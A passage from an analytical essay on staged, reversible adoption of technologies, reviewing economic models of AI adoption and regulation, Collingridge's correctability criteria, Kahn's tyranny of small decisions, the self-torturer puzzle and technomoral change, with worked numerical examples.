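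This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about damage. In the *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman also solve the model with damage that stays the same however good the technology becomes, and in that version faster growth speeds up adoption. If the middle row of the table is recalculated with damage fixed at its starting size, the sector should wait about eighteen months when the technology grows at 3% and about six months when it grows at 4%. They consider proportional damage more realistic for many of the feared harms of generative AI, since a better model writes better disinformation. That is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but less clear for harms such as pupils learning less because software does their homework, since that harm could reach its full size once the software is good enough. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth also speeds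 up adoption.

The assumption that a trapped sector never escapes matters even more. If trapped sectors instead escape after ten years on average, the loss in the example falls from 85 units to about 17. The expected loss is then 0.17 units a year, which is less than the gain of 0.2, so society should adopt immediately. The same holds if the technology grows at 4%. The nine years of caution therefore depend on the trap lasting for ever rather than for about a decade. In most of the cases of entrenchment already described, people could get out, though slowly and at a cost.

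Under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions for AI, full adoption should take about forty years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost sixty if it grows at 3.8%. With their discount rate of 4%, the total damage in a sector that cannot switch back is valued at 500 times its first-year damage in the faster case and about 70 times in the slower one. They set the starting risk at 20%, double the median answer in a survey of AI researchers about existential risk. The sixty-year figure is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, because small changes in the growth rate or the discount rate would change it greatly.

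Private firms would adopt sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. In the example with 3% growth, a firm that bears half the damage would adopt after little more than a year instead of nine. A government could correct this with a tax on use, which would have to start at half the sector's output and fall to about 23% of it after nine quiet years. If it cannot set a different tax for each sector, it can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a certain date and let the others choose. Unlike a single tax, which only delays every sector, such a ban can change which sector adopts first. For a society planning change in stages, the lesson is to order the stages by the damage they could do, since firms may choose a different order.

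Tewari shows that faster progress can delay adoption by a single company for a reason unrelated to disasters. A system installed today may capture only part of later improvements. Suppose that installing AI costs a company 1.2 units, that today's AI would earn it 1 unit a year and that the installed system captures a fifth of any improvement. If next year's AI is twice as good, installing now nets 1 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 1 unit over two years, while waiting nets 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. If next year's AI is three times as good, installing now nets 1.2 units and waiting nets 1.8. A company can keep its choice open by buying a system with replaceable parts, which captures more of the improvement and so gives the company less reason to wait.

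Tewari's company also has a third choice, a pilot that earns nothing now but teaches its staff to use AI. If the pilot costs 0.3 units and makes the staff 25% more effective, and AI triples in quality, the company earns 3.75 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.25 units, more than it would by waiting. Waiting gives the staff no practice. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economy, nobody has this reason to try a technology early, because everyone learns the same amount by watching.

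### When only use brings knowledge

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans argues that the case for delay depends on being able to learn about a technology without using it. He calls this "lab learning" and assumes learning by doing instead.

In his model, society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone). Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. If AI is harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Partial adoption reduces both in proportion. People initially believe that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance that they notice during the first period equals *x*, the share who have adopted it. A society in which 10% adopt therefore has a 10% chance of discovering the harm, and one that stays out learns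 nothing. Society values the second period at β times the first. The following example uses *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and β = 0.9.

Suppose first that society can abandon AI as soon as harm appears, and that μ = 0.35. If everyone adopts, the expected payoff in the first period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. But everyone then knows for certain whether AI is harmful. With probability 0.65 it is harmless and society keeps it, which is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. The total is 0.535, so full adoption is worthwhile although society expects to lose slightly at first. With μ = 0.4, the total is −0.2 + 0.54 = 0.34, and full adoption is still best. In general, full adoption pays if

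(*b* − μ*d*) + β(1 − μ)*b* > 0,

which holds here for any μ below about 0.487. Partial adoption is never better. Once enough people use AI for society to continue after a quiet first period, each further user adds the same amount to the expected payoff.

Now suppose that nobody who adopts AI can give it up. If it is harmless, everyone uses it in the second period and society gains *b*. If it is harmful, there is a chance 1 − *x* that nobody notices, everyone adopts it and society loses *d* − *b*. There is a chance *x* that people do notice, but then the share *x* who have already adopted are stuck, and society loses *x*(*d* − *b*). As long as a quiet first period makes people confident enough to go on, the expected payoff is

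*V*(*x*) = *x*(*b* − μ*d*) + β[(1 − μ)*b* − μ(*d* − *b*)(1 − *x* + *x*²)].

The term 1 − *x* + *x*² contains the whole conflict. More adoption makes it likelier that people discover the harm (−*x*) but leaves more of them stuck with it (+*x*²). Setting the slope of *V* to zero gives the best first-period share,

*x*\* = ½ + (*b* − μ*d*)/(2βμ(*d* − *b*)).

With μ = 0.35, the formula gives 46%, and adoption by that share of society has an expected payoff of about 0.09. Staying out gives 0, and adoption by everyone gives −0.095. With μ = 0.4, the formula gives 36%, but adoption by that share has an expected payoff of −0.09, so society should stay out. The table shows how the best first-period share changes with the starting belief.

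| Probability that AI is harmful | No possibility of learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 30% | Everyone | Everyone | 59% |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | 46% |
| 40% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 50% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Two of the thresholds printed in Gans's January 2024 draft do not follow from these payoffs. Under the first, full adoption of a reversible technology would be worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 0.905, because of a wrong sign in a denominator. Under the second, partial adoption of an irreversible technology would be worthwhile up to about 0.424, although the payoff turns negative at about 0.375. Neither error affects the main argument, and the abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy* (2025) also concludes that learning by doing generally favours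 faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption is reversible.

The journal's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, goes too far when it states that under learning by doing there is "no reason to delay". That is true only if adoption can be reversed. If it cannot, an optimistic society that puts the probability of harm from AI at 30% should hold back 41% of potential users, whereas it would let everyone adopt if it could not learn at all. Learning by doing pushes pessimists towards trying the technology and optimists towards limiting it, so both end up with a partial trial.

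In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for general readers, Gans draws two recommendations from this: run small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and change institutions to make adoption more reversible. His model strongly supports the second. With μ = 0.35, society's expected payoff is 0.535 if it can withdraw and 0.09 if it cannot, so it should be willing to give up almost half of one period's full benefit to make withdrawal possible.

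The advice about small experiments fits Gans's model less well, because there a 1% trial has only a 1% chance of revealing harm. Real trials can do much better when harms appear quickly. If a million people might adopt a technology that harms 1 user in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 users, or 0.3% of them, has a 95% chance of revealing the harm. With that chance, the example with μ = 0.4 gives an expected payoff of about 0.50 for an irreversible technology, compared with 0.34 for full adoption of a reversible one. Gans's assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to use therefore makes large trials look more necessary than they often are.

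For slow harms, his assumption is wrong in the other direction. If harm takes twenty years to appear and the first period lasts ten, a trial with 46% of society will show no harm in that period whether or not AI is harmful. People who took this as evidence of safety would go on to full adoption, and with μ = 0.35 their expected payoff would be −0.07 instead of 0.09, so they would have done better not to start.

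Testing before release is a middle course. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator either release an AI system immediately or test it in a sandbox, a restricted trial, and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that taxes on harm do not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one expects. While the regulator learns, a sandbox limits how many people may get stuck. Gans points out that tests outside real use can find direct effects but miss those that arise when everyone adjusts to the technology, such as the congestion caused by the navigation app.

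### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, also economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combine both ways of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In their model, what people know depends on the date and on the technology's scale, meaning how far it has spread or developed. A firm decides how fast to increase the scale. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares less than society about harm or more about gains. As the scale increases, society gains more if the technology is good and loses more if it is bad.

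The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. Suppose that a technology lasts for three periods and that either nobody, 10% of people or everyone can use it. In each period, full use gains society 1 unit if the technology is harmless and loses it 2 if it is harmful, and use by 10% of people has a tenth of the effect. The probability of harm is 30%. Researchers need the first period to develop a test for harm, and society can learn whether the technology is harmful only by running that test while at least 10% of people are using it. The number of users can never fall. The table gives society's total payoff, ignoring discounting.

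| Plan | If harmless | If harmful | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone from the first period | 3 | −6 | 0.30 |
| Nobody in the first period, then everyone without testing | 2 | −4 | 0.20 |
| 10% in the first period, then everyone if the test finds no harm | 2.1 | −0.6 | 1.29 |

The third plan is the best. Applied to a firm, it would cap scale at 10% from the first period until researchers have run the test, then either remove the cap or keep it at 10% permanently. This is an adaptive speed limit, a maximum scale for each date that depends on what the regulator has learned by then and never falls. A firm pays nothing if it stays within the cap but may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path she would choose if she ran the technology herself with the information she has.

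Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. In the first, the regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly how its interests differ from society's, and therefore wants the best guarantee in the worst case. No system of taxes, subsidies or bans guarantees society more than an adaptive speed limit does. The worst case is a firm that has no extra information and always goes as fast as the rule allows, which leaves society as well off as if the regulator had been in charge. If the firm holds back, society does at least as well.

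A regulator who caps the speed of adoption can safely leave the firm free to go more slowly. Suppose the firm enjoys all of society's gains but bears only a tenth of its losses. Without a cap, it would let everyone use the technology from the beginning. With one, it can still skip the first period if its own laboratory finds signs of danger, but it will do so only if it thinks harm is more than 83% likely. Society would want it to skip that period at any probability above 33%, so whenever the firm chooses to wait, society would want it to wait too.

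The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her rule. A rule is time-consistent if she can never replace the rest of it partway through with something that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best guarantee. A regulator could, for example, set the same caps but reward the firm for getting close to them. Her guarantee might be just as good, but she would later want to cancel the rewards, because they encourage a firm that has found bad news to carry on. A speed limit promises no such rewards. This matters politically because firms that expect a rule to change have a reason to try to influence the change.

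Both theorems rest on the assumption that scale can never be reduced. If people could stop using the technology in the example, full adoption from the first period would be worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, because a harmful technology would do damage for only one period before the test exposed it. Starting at 10% would be worth 1.41, so the speed limit, which is designed to prevent an irreversible mistake, would slow society down for no benefit. The assumption is accurate for a published weapon recipe but only partly accurate for a medicine, because doctors can stop prescribing it but the patients who have taken it remain exposed.

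Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that knowledge depends on the current scale and the date, but not on how long the technology has been in use at that scale. A regulator in their model could wait for years, then raise the scale in several quick steps and learn from each one as she took it. With DES, the long delay before the cancers appeared started only when a mother took the drug, so a later trial would have given its warning later. For harms like this, each stage needs its own observation period, and waiting before the stage does not shorten it.

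Koh and Sanguanmoo add a reason for going slowly that does not depend on learning. Time allows people to make a technology safer, for instance by writing laws or developing a vaccine. In their model, a bad technology can turn into a good one, but at a lower rate at larger scales because widespread harm is harder to repair. This changes the optimal path, but both theorems still hold. They leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. These are serious gaps for a proposal about regulation, because a regulator must be able to measure scale in order to cap it.

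### A known measure of harm and a fixed degree of irreversibility

All three models assume that the possible outcomes are known. Acemoglu and Lensman's society knows how much damage a disaster would do in each sector, Gans's society knows *b* and *d*, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator knows what each scale is worth in the good and bad states. People in the models are unsure only which state they are in and can give each state a probability, so they face risk, whereas Collingridge was concerned with ignorance. The doctors who first saw vaginal cancer in young women were not choosing between two states they had already described. A quiet period is evidence only about the harms people were watching for, so a society that treats it as reassurance about everything will lower μ too fast.

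The measure of harm also stays fixed in the models, so people judge a technology after ten years of use by the standard they held at the start. If living with the technology changes what they count as harm, there is no single *d* for them to learn about.

The degree of irreversibility is fixed too, at η for Acemoglu and Lensman and at either zero or complete for the others. But entrenchment usually grows while people are learning. In Gans's example with μ = 0.4, if society believes that only a quarter of adopters would be stuck if harm appeared, full adoption has an expected payoff of −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 2) = 0.16, so society goes ahead. During the first period, however, employers retrain their staff, schools rewrite their courses and the old suppliers close, and by the end nobody can go back. Society should have expected a payoff of −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 2) = −0.38. Its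 belief about whether AI was harmful was reasonable, and it learned the truth by the end of the first period, but it overestimated how much of the first step it would still be able to undo.

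## Correctable decisions, and whether small steps add up to an irreversible change

Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct is useful only if people can recognise such decisions in advance. He believed they can, because a system's design shows whether it would be easy to change, even when nobody can foresee its effects.

### Collingridge's criteria

Collingridge reduced the art of deciding under ignorance to three rules, which Croy quotes: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. He regarded the rules as equivalent. Genus and Stirling draw attention to another quality he recommended, insensitivity to error. In outline, he used the terms like this:

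- A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage that they can soon repair at little expense.
- A system is controllable if the people who run it can change its course effectively, quickly and cheaply. The control cost is what they pay to apply a remedy once a decision has proved mistaken.
- A choice is flexible if it leaves many other choices open.
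- A technology is insensitive to error if people can find and remedy a mistake in a short time, and if the mistaken choice turns out little worse than the correct one.

Suppose a region's demand for electricity will grow by either 1,000 or 3,000 megawatts over ten years. Planners can build three stations of 1,000 megawatts for £1 billion each. These take eight years to build, so the planners must order all three now. Alternatively, they can build stations of 50 megawatts, which take two years, and order more only as demand grows. The small stations cost £65 million each, or 30% more per megawatt, because they lose the economies of scale that come from building in large units.

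| | Three large stations | Up to sixty small stations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build one | 8 years | 2 years |
| Total cost if demand grows by 3,000 megawatts | £3.0 billion | £3.9 billion |
| Total cost if demand grows by 1,000 megawatts | £3.0 billion | £1.3 billion |
| Most that planners can lose by choosing wrongly | £1.7 billion | £0.9 billion |

The small stations are easier to correct, because engineers will discover a fault in the design after two years, when only a few stations need repair. They are also easier to control, since planners can adjust supply by 50 megawatts at two years' notice. Planners can still choose another fuel for the stations they have not yet ordered, and a wrong forecast costs them less.

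Choosing small stations over large ones loses economies of scale, which costs £0.9 billion if demand grows fast. Planners who think fast growth is more than about 65% likely should expect the large stations to be cheaper. Collingridge acknowledged that flexibility is generally expensive, but he thought people underestimated the cost of inflexibility. In his later work he looked for warning signs of inflexibility: long building times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

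Croy thinks the cost of keeping decisions correctable undermines the proposal. In 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars or how much damage the pollution would do, so nobody could have said how much to spend on being able to correct it. The mistakes might also have been rare or trivial. A society in a hurry, such as one looking for a cure for AIDS, may reasonably choose a less flexible path. He concludes that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development should be correctable.

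The objection is half right. An engineer can work out what smaller units or a shorter building time will cost without knowing what will go wrong. She cannot work out how much they will save, so she cannot say whether they are worth the cost. Croy's more modest rule avoids this calculation, but it works only if somebody maintains the correctable option while most people use something else.

Many small units can also be harder to control than a few large ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the good safety records of nuclear power and civil aviation partly to the way their risks are concentrated in fairly few facilities, or in highly standardised designs, run by technically competent organisations. Regulators can watch such facilities closely, and lessons spread easily between them. A government that wants to change sixty small stations may have to deal with sixty owners.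 However, a technology can be very safe and still expensive to abandon, so nuclear power's safety record does not refute Collingridge's complaint that it is inflexible.

The car is a harder case for Collingridge's criteria. Each car is a small unit that a factory can build quickly, a buyer who regrets the purchase can sell it within a week, and in 1908 there was little specialised infrastructure. By these tests the car was very easy to correct, yet Collingridge himself uses it as an example of a technology that became very hard to change. Buyers could easily reverse their own purchases, but it was hard to reverse the combined effect of millions of purchases and the roads and suburbs that people built to suit them.

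### Small steps as a method

The idea that small steps protect people from large mistakes is older than Collingridge's work. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted piecemeal engineering, which reforms one institution at a time, with utopian engineering, which remakes a whole society according to a blueprint. He argued that if a new unemployment insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is not very great and people can readjust the scheme without much difficulty. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he added that a reformer who changes too much at once cannot tell which change caused which effect.

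Popper's point about causes suggests a shorter judging time, and his point about damage suggests a longer reversal window. The claim about damage is weaker. A state pension is a single institution, but after forty years many workers will have saved less because they were counting on it, and a parliament could not withdraw it without ruining some of them.

Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) described how administrators decide. They cannot compare every possible policy by every value they hold, so they compare the present policy with a few that differ slightly from it, choose one, and later repeat the process. Genus and Stirling point out that he thought adjustments by the people affected help to prevent the worst mistakes of central planning, and that small changes can still add up to a large one. Collingridge turned this approach into a rule that societies should avoid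 decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling see a tension between that rule and problems such as climate change, which seem to need urgent and broad transformation.

Van de Poel's framework for experimental technology, published in print in 2016, contains sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment in society. He derived them from four principles of medical ethics.

| Principle | Conditions |
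|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. The organisers monitor the effects, contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible, avoid lock-in and do not weaken society's resilience. They are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. |
| Doing good | People can reasonably expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for running, judging and stopping the experiment. |
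| Respecting autonomy | The people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it. Democratically legitimate institutions have approved it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or particularly benefit. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. The organisers can reverse any harm or, if not, compensate for it. |

These conditions cover what Collingridge's criteria leave out, such as who may start an experiment and who may leave it. Some are hard to meet outside a laboratory. For example, a resident who dislikes the closure of a shopping street to cars can withdraw only by moving house. The conditions also apply to one experiment at a time. An organiser who checks for lock-in at each of ten stages may find each time that she can stop the newest stage, without checking whether she can still go back to the beginning.

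### The tyranny of small decisions

People may be unable to undo a whole change even if they can undo each of its steps. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn gave the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, the town in New York State where he taught. The train was the one reliable way in and out in bad weather, but in good weather most travellers preferred to drive, fly or take a bus. The railway lost money on its passengers and ended the service.

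An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody wants it. Suppose 10,000 residents each make ten trips a year. On nine of them the weather is good and driving is $3 cheaper than the train, so they drive. On the one snowy trip they all pay $8 for the train. The railway takes in $80,000 a year and costs $200,000 to run, so it closes. Yet each resident would have paid $30 a year on top of the fare to keep the train for the snowy day, or $300,000 in total, and a levy of $12 each would have covered the loss. Residents were never asked to choose between the levy and losing the train. On each fine day they chose only between driving and taking the train, and one more $8 fare would not have saved the line.

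Each decision to drive was completely reversible, since the driver could take the train the next day, but enough of these decisions ended the train service. Kahn's example shows that a series of free and reversible choices is not evidence that people would have chosen the result. It does not show that the people of Ithaca were worse off, because nobody offered them a levy to keep the train, and they may have preferred to save the money.

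A council that plans its stages has an advantage over Ithaca's travellers, because it can vote on the whole change. But even a well-informed person who makes every decision can go wrong if they compare each step only with the one before.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a portable device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0, which is off, to 1,000. The increments are so small that he cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, quotes the rules:

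- At the start of each week the man may freely try out and compare different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was.
- At any other time he may only stay where he is or advance by one setting.
- He may advance only one setting a week, and he may never go back.
- He receives $10,000 for each advance.

At every setting, one more step will feel no different and bring him $10,000, so he seems to have good reason to take it. If he always does, he will reach setting 1,000 after about nineteen years with $10 million, but in so much pain that he would give back all the money to switch the device off.

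The weekly trials let the man find out how any setting feels before he commits himself to it, so ignorance plays no part and his judging time is practically zero. Letting him go back would not help much either. Suppose he could go down one setting a week by repaying $10,000. At 1,000, a step back to 999 would feel no better and would cost him money, so the same comparison that led him up the dial would keep him at the top. He would return only if he could jump a long way down in one move.

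Suppose that he can judge settings well when they are at least 150 apart, and that the table shows, in millions of dollars, how much he has earned and how much he would pay to be free of the pain.

| Setting | Money | Harm from pain | Money minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| 450 | 4.50 | 3.24 | 1.26 |
| 600 | 6.00 | 5.76 | 0.24 |
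| 750 | 7.50 | 9.00 | −1.50 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 16.00 | −6.00 |

One response is that the man miscounts. Between settings 300 and 450 he gains $1.5 million and suffers an extra $1.8 million of harm, so the average step brings him $10,000 and does $12,000 of harm. At least one step must therefore do more harm than the money is worth, whether or not he can feel it. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, describes a test that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy use to support this response. If the man repeatedly described his pain at each setting, he would call some settings "moderately painful" slightly more often than their neighbours, and this would be evidence of a difference in pain.

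Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now. They add that the puzzle returns when each step carries a small independent risk. If every cigarette has the same tiny chance of causing a mutation that leads to cancer, a smoker faces the same choice each time, and smoking the next one never becomes less worthwhile. The standard theory of rational choice then seems to allow only never smoking or always smoking, although it looks sensible to smoke a few and give up.

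Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. An author must write on many occasions, but no single occasion is necessary, so she can always read one more newspaper article and still finish. Living a life fairly free of pain is a similar project. It requires the self-torturer to stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, and it permits him to refuse the money at each step, even though he would do better to accept if that step were his only choice. If he goes all the way to 1,000, he has behaved irrationally over the whole series without making an irrational choice at any step.

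This gives a plan for the whole series less authority than many philosophers want. Quinn thought that a man who sensibly decides at the start where to stop, and correctly foresees the relevant facts, should keep to that decision. Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree. They see nothing irrational in planning to stop at 25 but stopping at 26, with more money and an acceptable level of pain. They hold that a person may refuse a harmless-looking step for the sake of the whole but never has to.

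White objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman do not explain when this permission applies. Suppose a nuclear plant near your office starts leaking radiation while you are writing an article. Finishing the article requires typing, but you clearly should not stay to type when you could finish it safely at home. He also rejects solutions that depend on the self-torturer actually having made a plan, because they cannot explain what is wrong with a man who never makes one and ends up at 1,000. In his view, the self-torturer may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made any plan, and this rule forbids some steps that look harmless.

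White uses a proposal from the philosopher Erik Carlson to find the last reasonable step. A person should stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one, and if he cannot tell neighbouring settings apart, he should compare settings that are further apart. In the table, that means stopping at 300. Comparing each setting only with 0 is not enough, because even at 600 the man is slightly better off than when he started, although he has lost most of what he had gained at 300.

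Philosophers have not settled the matter. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's account fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer too. The sorites is the ancient puzzle about when a heap stops being a heap as someone removes one grain at a time. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that advancing is better than staying at every step, but argues that it is sometimes not what the self-torturer ought to do.

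The disagreement matters for societies that change in stages, because their position differs from the self-torturer's. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, the self-torturer needs no fixed plan because he decides under certainty and fully controls the outcome, so he can rely on himself to stop later. A council cannot rely on its successors, some of whom may profit from the next stage, and this favours setting a rule in advance. But White's rule covers only choices that people were able to plan for at the outset, and it does not apply if circumstances have changed in ways they could not reasonably have foreseen. With a new technology, circumstances usually have changed in this way, so a society needs a stopping point more than the self-torturer does but knows less about where to put it.

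### Ten stages that build on one another

Each of the self-torturer's steps adds the same small amount of current, but the stages of a social change often depend on one another. Suppose a town gives up cash in ten stages, one a year. The buses stop taking coins first, followed by the car parks and the market stalls. Later the council pays benefits only to mobile phones, the bank closes its counter and the firm that delivered banknotes leaves. After the tenth stage, the council cannot undo the first just by putting coin boxes back on the buses. Passengers would need somewhere to get coins and the bus company would need somewhere to deposit them, so the council would have to undo the later stages as well.

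Suppose that undoing a stage costs £1 million, plus £0.2 million for each earlier stage that people have adapted to it. Undoing the newest of *n* stages then costs 1 + 0.2(*n* − 1), in millions of pounds. Undoing all of them, starting with the newest, costs

*C*(*n*) = *n* + 0.1*n*(*n* − 1).

| Stages completed | Cost of undoing the newest stage | Cost of returning to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.0 million | £1.0 million |
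| 2 | £1.2 million | £2.2 million |
| 4 | £1.6 million | £5.2 million |
| 5 | £1.8 million | £7.0 million |
| 6 | £2.0 million | £9.0 million |
| 8 | £2.4 million | £13.6 million |
| 10 | £2.8 million | £19.0 million |

The council can find £3 million in any year's budget, and it can borrow up to £8 million for an emergency. After each of the ten stages, it can truthfully tell residents that it could afford to undo that stage. But after the sixth, it can no longer afford to undo all the stages completed so far. Councillors can't see this from the sixth stage alone, because undoing it costs only £0.2 million more than undoing the fifth.

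The council could still go back gradually, undoing one stage a year from its ordinary budget. That would take ten years and bring little benefit early on, since a bank counter is of little use while no shop or bus accepts coins. Several successive councils would have to keep paying for a reversal that was worthwhile only near the end. Each would have a reason not to take the next step back, like the self-torturer who may retreat one setting at a time.

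The pace of the stages affects whether the council learns of a harm while it can still afford to reverse the change. Suppose it takes six years to find out whether cashless buses have left many old people stranded at home. At one stage a year, six stages are complete by then, and going back costs £9 million, which the council cannot raise. At one stage every two years, only three are complete, and going back costs £3.6 million. A faster pace also makes it harder to tell which stage, perhaps the second or the fourth, is keeping old people at home. This difficulty was Popper's reason for changing little at a time.

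The council could avoid much of this by keeping the stages independent. If the buses could go back to coins whatever the shops and the bank did, the council could undo the first stage for £1 million at any time. But every stage would then have to work both with and without cash, and the town would gain much less, because most of the savings come from no longer handling cash at all.

### What staging needs beyond small steps

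People who change things in stages need to compare the present with the starting point and with the best earlier stage, as well as with last year. The self-torturer can do this easily, because every week he can turn the dial back to 0 and feel the difference. A town cannot briefly go back to how it was, so it has to survey its residents before the first stage, including on matters that nobody yet suspects will be important, or find a similar town that is not changing. The people in that other town must go without any benefits of the change for years, and may refuse to do so.

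Without such a record, a town becomes like the character Tenenbaum and Raffman call the amnesiac self-torturer. He has forgotten the earlier settings, thinks his pain comes from an accident and expects no more offers, so accepting each one seems rational for him. Twenty years after the buses stopped taking coins, many of the town's adults will never have paid a fare in cash.

The town also needs to set stopping rules before the first stage, when few people have a stake in continuing. For example, the council could agree to halt if bus journeys by people over 75 fall by a tenth. Such rules will stop some good changes too. If each of ten harmless stages has a 5% chance of triggering the rule by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The rules also cover only harms that somebody has thought of. The council can cover others by making each stage lapse after a fixed period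 unless it votes to renew it. But shops will invest less in a system that may lapse, so the trial will reveal less about how the town would live with a permanent change. A cap on scale, like the speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, avoids that problem but delays the benefits.

The rules must be revisable, because the council may have written them badly. But if the majority that wants the next stage can change them by an ordinary vote, the rules won't keep it from going ahead. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make the rules harder to evade, but it would also make a bad rule harder to correct, so a stopping rule can itself fail Collingridge's test.

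Finally, the old system has to stay in working order. Suppose the town could keep one bank counter, the coin boxes and the delivery contract for £0.4 million a year, which would cut the cost of returning after ten stages from £19 million to £5 million. Over the ten years it would spend £4 million for the chance to save £14 million, which is worthwhile if there is more than about a 29% chance that it will want to go back. The town could be justified in spending more to keep that option if being stuck with the new system would cause severe harm.

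The old system also needs users, because drivers forget how to handle coins and unused machines break without anyone noticing. Some residents would therefore have to keep paying in cash, and everyone else would have to pay for a service they hardly used, as the people of Ithaca would have paid for a train they took once a year. Such spending is easy to cut when money is short.

Some changes make it impossible to keep the old arrangement as a fallback. When Sweden switched its traffic from the left to the right in September 1967, it could not keep a few drivers on the left in case the change proved a mistake. Collingridge's rule against decisions that cannot be taken incrementally would have prohibited the switch.

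## When a stage changes the values by which it is judged

A town that keeps its coin boxes working can return to cash, but it will do so only if people still think that something was lost when cash went. Collingridge assumes that people learn more about a technology's effects over the years but keep the same standard for calling those effects harmful. This was a fair assumption for the car, since people in 1908 would have disliked smog as much as their grandchildren did. But some technologies also change what people want and approve of, so people judge such a stage at its end by a different standard from the one they had at the start.

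Suppose a town gives parents an app that shows where their children are. Before it is introduced, most parents think that a ten-year-old should be able to wander for an afternoon without anyone knowing exactly where she is. Three years later, most of them check the map several times a day and think that a parent who doesn't is careless. A survey finds strong approval. Nothing about the app has surprised anyone, and the council could still switch it off, so the stage meets the condition *J* < *R*. Yet it is unclear how much weight the survey deserves, because the same parents would have called this outcome bad three years earlier.

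### The pill and sexual morality

Philosophers call such a shift technomoral change, a subject on which the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra did much of the early work. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, identify six ways in which it happens:

- A technology adds options. Ventilators made it possible to keep organs alive after the brain had stopped working, and most ethicists came to accept taking organs for donation from people in that state.
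- It changes what an option costs, as contraception did for sex outside marriage.
- It makes new relationships possible, such as friendships between people who have never met.
- It changes what people expect of each other. Email has created a duty to reply promptly in many workplaces.
- It shifts power. American car buyers who could compare prices online and hang up on a pushy salesman met with more honest selling.
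- It changes what people perceive. Ultrasound shows expectant parents the foetus as a separate being and a possible patient.

Contraception is the case researchers have discussed most. Sex outside marriage was taboo partly because it so often led to an unwanted pregnancy. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut the risk of pregnancy from over 85% a year to under 5%. The taboo weakened, even in countries whose main religion still condemns the practice.

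The change then spread to births outside marriage, though contraception might have been expected to make them rarer. Danaher and Sætra report the economist Marina Adshade's explanation that, once sex outside marriage was acceptable, some of the couples who had it used no contraception or their contraception failed. Suppose that, of 1,000 unmarried women, 60 have sex without contraception and 51 of those become pregnant in a year. If the taboo disappears, another 400 have sex with contraception and 20 of those become pregnant. Each woman who uses contraception runs a much smaller risk, but the total rises from 51 pregnancies to 71. As births outside marriage became common, they too lost much of their stigma.

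A committee listing the possible harms of the pill in 1950 would probably have included more sex outside marriage. That forecast would have been right, but a committee reviewing the pill in 1990 would have seen little harm in that increase. The first committee would have had the knowledge that Collingridge says is missing at an early stage, but by 1990 the values that made the increase count as a harm had changed.

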